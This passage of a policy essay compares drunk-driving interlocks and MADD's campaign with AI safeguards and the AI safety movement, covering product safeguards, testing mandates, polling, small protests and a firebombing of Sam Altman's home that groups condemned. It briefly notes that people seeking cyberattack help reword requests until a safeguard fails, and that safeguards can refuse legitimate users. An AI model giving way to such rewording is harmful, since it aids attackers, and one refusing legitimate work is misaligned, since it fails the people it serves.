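MADD replies that the law doesn't authorise anyone to collect, store, sell or share drivers' data, and that it would reject any technology that gave the police or the government access. But MADD won't be making the cars, and a law that doesn't authorise data collection doesn't necessarily forbid it, so drivers' protection depends largely on a rule that NHTSA has yet to write. That rule could require the car to process each reading on board and delete it immediately.

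The public seems willing, at least in principle, to accept cars that stop impaired people from driving. *Public Support for Vehicle Technology to Prevent Operation by Impaired Drivers* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports a national survey in which 65 percent agreed that the technology should be standard in all new vehicles. A 2009 survey found about as much support, but only if the system was fast, accurate and unobtrusive, and fewer than half would have paid extra for it. Auto Innovators (2024), the carmakers' trade association, warned that people who never drive drunk might not tolerate even an occasional false alarm. Its members have a stake in the matter, since they would have to fit and guarantee the system, but the warning is plausible. Support could fall quickly once the system stopped sober people from driving.

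### Safeguards inside AI products

AI companies also build safeguards into their products, and some of them work much like the car devices.

| Safeguard | How it works | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for minors | Chat time limits, alerts to parents, built-in mental-health resources | Required in California by SB 1119 |
| Cyber and biology safeguards in Claude Fable 5.2 | Restrict dangerous uses of a model that Anthropic also offers to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2 | Voluntary |
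| Removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot left it out of the training data | Voluntary |

Default protections for minors began as company decisions, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, before California made several of them compulsory. They can protect a child only if the company can tell that the user is one, and age checks make the same two kinds of mistake as alcohol sensors. If a chatbot had 100 million adult users and mistook 1 percent of them for teenagers, a million adults would get the restricted version. That is a smaller nuisance than a car that won't start, and an adult could correct it by proving their age. But the proof might be an identity document, which raises the privacy problem again.

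Anthropic's safeguards address catastrophic AI risk more directly. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An interlock restricts people who have already offended, whereas here everyone starts with the restriction and Anthropic lifts it for those it trusts. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a vaccine lab that Fable keeps refusing can apply for Mythos. But the dangerous abilities still exist, so public safety depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants and guards the model.

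The Chinese company Moonshot tried to keep some of those abilities out of the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that leaving out cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the safeguard removed only a small part of the new model's gain, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot had a good reason to work on the training data, since it released the model's weights in November, as Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) notes. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or block requests. But they can also train it further, which might restore the missing knowledge.

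No American law required either company to take these steps. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their controls, so Anthropic could weaken Fable's safeguards if customers found them annoying. It might then have to disclose a greater risk in its published assessment.

### Mandating a safeguard before anyone can measure it

Congress ordered carmakers to fit a technology that did not exist in usable form. The argument for the order is that carmakers had little reason to hurry without one. DADSS had been running for 13 years when the law passed, and carmakers were paying the industry's share of the work on a device that they would have to explain to irritated customers. Several suppliers have announced products since then, and new safety ratings may also have encouraged them. Europe's crash-testing programme planned to award points for impairment detection from mid-2026, and IIHS intends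 to include impairment detection in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

But Congress also kept the general requirement for an objective test, which NHTSA can't yet satisfy. The agency has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on, partly because no rule requires carmakers to build them. Even a finished rule may be delayed. In 2024 NHTSA issued one for automatic emergency braking, with specific test speeds, and in November 2026 it proposed to delay compliance by two years, to 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the administrator's explanation that the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

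Congress could have broken the deadlock by requiring the measurement first. Several states already run official vehicles with an earlier DADSS sensor that drivers have to breathe towards. A larger trial could test the passive sensor in ordinary cars without letting it stop them, and count how often it would have blocked a sober driver. Completing 30,000 sober trips without a false alarm would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 10,000. A thousand cars making three trips a day could complete those trips in ten days, but showing a rate below one in a million would take nearly three years. The trial would also need to include cold weather, drunk passengers and drivers who had just used hand sanitiser. The law could make the device compulsory once it met a published standard, so that neither the agency nor the industry could delay indefinitely by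 calling for more research.

Legislators could use the same sequence for AI safeguards that protect minors or block dangerous requests. They could first require companies to let independent testers measure how often a safeguard fails and how often it obstructs legitimate users, with both rates published, and set a minimum standard later. The rate of obstruction is fairly easy to estimate, because legitimate requests are plentiful. The failure rate is harder to estimate than it is for cars. Drunk drivers' breath will change little over the years, but people who want help with a cyberattack will change their wording until something works, so a safeguard that passed in January might fail in June. A law would have to require repeated testing and let testers invent new attacks.

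Regulators don't yet have an equivalent of the breath test for loss of control over an advanced AI system, so they can't set a pass mark for preventing it. But they can require developers to disclose what they tested and to let outsiders check.

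## Whether AI risk can sustain a mass movement

To make AI testing and disclosure compulsory, legislators would have to vote against the wishes of a rich industry. MADD's families gave legislators a reason to cast such votes on drunk driving. People worried about catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether to build a similar movement, and some think the attempt would do harm.

### The case for mobilising the public

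Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argues that AI safety has relied too much on people working inside companies and governments. Elmore thinks insiders achieve more when outsiders apply pressure. A politician can point to voters when resisting lobbyists, and a company has more reason to accept a moderate proposal if the alternative is a hostile campaign. Elmore draws on animal welfare, where some groups work with meat producers while others protest against the same companies.

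Supporters of this view often cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the models down. Its backers had tried to keep it moderate, but much of the industry opposed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Other gains from inside work have proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

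Research on American politics gives the argument some support. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while those of economic elites and organised interests had much more. If that is right, public support for a policy does little to bring it about until someone organises the supporters.

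Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators, says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most lawmakers and ordinary people have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. He thinks campaigners mainly need to inform people rather than overcome their resistance.

A survey at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk fits this view. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after the talk, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience that starts at 50 percent is not typical, and the survey didn't measure whether people acted on their beliefs.

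### Leicht's objections

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He points out that the most useful policies keep changing. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations for training a model, would already be unworkable in its aims. Experts can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but members who joined because of that proposal may feel betrayed.

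A limit on computing goes out of date as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the computing needed halves every year, and a model takes 10²⁵ operations today, one equally capable would take about 6 × 10²³ after four years, and the old limit would no longer cover it.

MADD changed its demands too, and Lightner's quarrel with it over the 0.08 limit supports Leicht's warning about betrayal. But MADD could justify each new demand by the number of people still dying. Leicht also makes the comparison with road safety, observing that road deaths let campaigners move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, and campaigners might even celebrate something counterproductive, such as a company keeping its most advanced models for internal use.

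Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, so any movement large enough to matter would consist mainly of them. A politician could then satisfy them with a law that did nothing about the most dangerous models.

Another danger is *astroturfing*, organising a campaign from above and passing it off as spontaneous. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. Legislators don't need the votes of 5,000 activists, but they may see the activists as a sign of a much wider public mood. They will stop doing so if they learn that donors assembled the group. Opponents already make this accusation. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), published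 on the conservative site HotAir, ridiculed a small September protest.

Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, like Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups would be harder for advocates of other causes to take over, and one group's mistakes would do less damage to the rest.

On changing policies, Elmore answers that a movement only has to establish what the law should achieve, and legislators and experts can work out how. MADD is a poor precedent for this because its best-known demands were specific, such as a drinking age of 21. On capture, PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

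MADD's history seems to weaken the astroturfing objection, because the group took federal seed money and hired a direct-mail firm without losing its credibility. But bereaved parents led MADD, and a campaign about catastrophic risk can't recruit their equivalent. Leicht's own proposal also leaves a gap, because narrow groups can win laws on chatbots or deepfakes, but someone still has to build political support for rules on loss of control. At present, that job falls mostly to the experts.

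In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that experts can't succeed alone. McCoy expects Congress to act on AI regardless, and organised constituencies to shape the result. The moratorium vote is consistent with both positions. Public opposition helped to change the Senate's mind, but Leicht says PauseAI's part was small beside the campaign led by Steve Bannon, so a movement devoted to AI safety may not have been necessary.

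### Agreement is not priority

Majorities already accept much of what the campaigners say. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In that survey, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to escape human control. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 69 percent of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19 percent were excited.

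People answer differently when they have to compare AI extinction with other worries. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) asked people to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. Only 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The figure for AI may well have risen since.

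The wording "somewhat likely" probably makes Americans look more alarmed than they are. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, in which the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5 percent. The YouGov question set no time limit, and opinions may have changed between the surveys. Still, many people seem to use "somewhat likely" for a danger they consider real but remote. But participants in the five studies also thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources.

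Even if most Americans fear human extinction from AI, legislators can't conclude that those people will vote on the issue. AI seems to have decided few votes in the 2026 midterms.

### What made people willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. It had registered its plan for the experiment in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

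| AI harm | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction scored 14, the lowest of all the harms tested. The index presumably rates each harm relative to the top one, which scored exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Nor does it mean that reading about extinction made people less willing to act than before.

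Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding proposal, describes eight groups. If the final experiment also had eight, each group had about 430 people, and a difference in petition signing of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. The gap between 100 and 14 is probably real, but small differences in the middle of the ranking are less reliable. The lab has also received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, though advance registration limited the lab's freedom to favour environmental messages.

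A larger problem, acknowledged in the proposal itself, is that messages may work in an experiment without producing a movement. Signing a petition at the end of a survey takes seconds, while MADD's chapter leaders gave up their evenings for years. The results may also depend on the news. During the experiment, a scandal broke over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and participants' written answers showed more anger about child safety. The experiment did not test harm to children from AI companions as a separate message.

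*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 people and also found that existential risk was the least mobilising subject. Jobs and children were the most mobilising. The two studies differ on the best message, but their shared finding about existential risk matters more for a campaign on extinction.

People's opinions are a poor guide to whether they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. This finding applies only loosely to leaflets, because reading one is different from talking with a chatbot, but it suggests that campaigners should test messages by counting signatures or phone calls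 instead of asking readers whether they are worried.

Campaigners who start with concerns about jobs or children can also talk about extinction. In three experiments with 10,800 people, summarised by Neuroscience News, headlines about catastrophic AI risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But the experiments don't show whether someone who joins over an electricity bill will later support rules on dangerous models.

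### Small protests and crowded town halls

Protests against advanced AI have been small.

| Protest in 2026 | Turnout |
|---|---|
| London, February, PauseAI's largest so far | About 300 |
| Outside Anthropic, San Francisco, March | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| Dreamforce technology conference, San Francisco, September | About two dozen |
| Outside OpenAI, San Francisco, October | About two dozen |
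| One college campus in New York State, October | Dozens |

The September figure comes from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The last two protests were part of a national walkout. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes rallies across 50 cities and campuses, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covers the New York campus. If each of 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been about 1,200.

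Local opposition to data centres is much larger. By mid-2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against them, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, although stalled projects may still go ahead. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a project, and elsewhere officials moved meetings outdoors to fit everyone in. Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but opposition to data centres has clearly had more political effect.

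Opponents of a data centre have a particular site to defend and a local board that can refuse permission. Their water and electricity bills give them a personal stake. MADD's volunteers could also act locally, by watching a judge in a county courtroom and helping to vote that judge out. But no town board decides whether a company may train a more powerful model. Blocking a data centre may slow AI development a little, but the company can build elsewhere, and the neighbours may be satisfied if it does.

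Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded in August 2026 by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions, is trying to unite these causes. It organised the October walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement. Outside OpenAI's office, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". McCoy would presumably see this as a useful coalition, while Leicht would see it as the beginning of capture.

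The coalition also leans left. The campaign against drunk driving appealed to politicians of both parties, and opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws came partly from the populist right. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that AI must not become as partisan as climate change. A coalition made up largely of progressive organisations could make partisanship harder to avoid, even if it brought in many volunteers.

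Poor turnout doesn't by itself mean failure. Senators saw only a few MADD supporters in the gallery in 1984, and ControlAI has won over legislators without any crowd. But legislators knew that thousands of other families had suffered the same loss as those few parents. Two dozen protesters outside OpenAI have to persuade a legislator that they represent anyone else. The state of the movement makes this harder. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report for Social Change Lab, found the movement small and divided between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction.

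### "Freeze AI" and the superintelligence ban

Movements favor demands that fit on a placard, such as "Freeze AI Now." The message experiment compared harms, not demands, so it doesn't show whether a simple demand brings in more people. MADD's experience suggests that simplicity helps most when the demand can also become law with little change, as with "21," which was both a slogan and a drinking age that a bartender could apply.

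The word "AI" covers too much to give a mass movement a single target. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word doesn't refer to any coherent thing, and that protesting against AI as if it were a single agent reinforces the companies' hype and power. An organiser could reply that nobody expects a slogan to define its terms. But a law eventually has to define them, and those definitions will determine who opposes it.

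The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows the difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would reach systems people already use.

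Sanders and Casar had a reason to include precursors. A law that covered only superintelligence might not apply until a company had already built something it couldn't control, and no regulator has an agreed test for superintelligence. But a law that covers earlier warning signs is likely to catch more ordinary products. NHTSA faces a similar choice over alcohol sensors, where a stricter setting stops more drunk drivers and also more sober ones.

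People who want to halt advanced AI development may accept that some existing systems would become illegal, but many voters probably wouldn't. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and a person can fear superintelligence without wanting to lose a tool they use at work. The 0.08 limit, by contrast, didn't require people to give up driving or drinking.

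In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress: a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, or AI that builds better AI. This would leave most customers' products alone. But engineers at AI companies use AI to write software, so a law would have to specify how much of the work a model may do. Casar's change of emphasis after two months somewhat supports Leicht's claim that demands in this field don't last. It may also be ordinary bargaining, in which a broad bill makes a narrower one look reasonable. Sanders was still calling for the broader ban in December (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, December 2026).

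### Conditions that MADD had

Without a past catastrophe, campaigners have relied on warnings from people inside the industry. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. News organisations around the world covered it, and Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported on its effect on families. Insiders can evidently get the press attention that Lightner got, but they haven't yet drawn enough protesters to fill a street, even at the Dreamforce rally nine days after Coxon resigned.

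A smaller AI disaster might change that, but it might not produce lasting reform. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments' interest in preventing the next pandemic faded as life returned to normal. Drunk driving killed people every week, so MADD never had to rely on the memory of a single event.

The benefits of AI are also harder to separate from the danger than they were with drunk driving. People could still drink and still drive, as long as they didn't do both at once. A freeze on new models would let people keep the chatbots they already have, so it would demand less sacrifice than its critics sometimes imply. But companies would lose the products they are investing in, and patients might lose treatments that a better model could have helped find. Advocates of a freeze have to argue that the danger of a catastrophe outweighs these benefits, when nobody has seen either one.

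Rivalry between countries also makes the argument harder. Congress could use highway money to get neighbouring states to adopt the same law, but no higher authority can do that with the United States and China. PauseAI proposes a treaty instead. The Stop the AI Race protest in March asked company leaders to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. That condition answers the objection that a rival would overtake any company that stopped, but Transformer suggests that such hedged demands limit turnout.

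Time may be the greatest difference between the two movements. The first federal grants for stricter state laws came two years after MADD's founding, and the federal drinking-age law came two years after that. Every state had a drinking age of 21 after eight years and a 0.08 limit after 24. At MADD's pace, a campaigner who expects dangerous AI within five years would have time only for the equivalent of the two federal laws, and MADD had the help of earlier federal research. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from Britain's campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. Yet Parliament took 20 years to ban the slave trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and slavery took about three more decades to end fully. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a lifelong campaigner on inequality and climate change, describes contests against governments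 and corporations as slow at best and doubts that there is time for one.

Legislators can move faster than this. California passed its stricter chatbot law 13 months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, but that law dealt with deaths like his. A campaign to prevent a first catastrophe needs legislators to act just as quickly without a past case to point to.

### Threats and violence

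In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had allegedly made a threat. Reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that the man had written online about existential risk from AI. Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation.

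The man arrested over the firebomb had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Several groups, including PauseAI, already barred their members from illegal activity. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, over clips in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

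No published survey seems to have measured whether the attack on Altman's home changed support for AI safety. Some people on Instagram and Reddit joked about it approvingly, but people who choose to comment aren't a representative sample of the public. Their hostility to AI executives may also have had little to do with fear of human extinction.

The closest evidence comes from research on climate protest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a movement's *radical flank*, its most confrontational members, can draw attention to the cause or tarnish everyone in it. The lab credits Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular, with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading a single article about a protest had generally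 favourable but weak effects on British opinion. Neither finding suggests that violence would help, because blocking a road is very different from firebombing a house.

Leicht adds that moderates benefit from a radical flank only when the public can tell the two apart. That may be difficult in AI safety, where few people know the organisations and some of them share funders. Violence therefore seems more likely to damage the cause than to help it, mainly because opponents could use it to discredit peaceful groups.

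Campaigners also have to consider whether their message encourages violence. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may decide that an attack is justified. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change did not lead to comparable violence against oil executives, and argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. AI safety groups could try to give frightened newcomers more to do, as MADD's chapters did. But if the reports about the man arrested in April are accurate, finding a peaceful group did not stop him.
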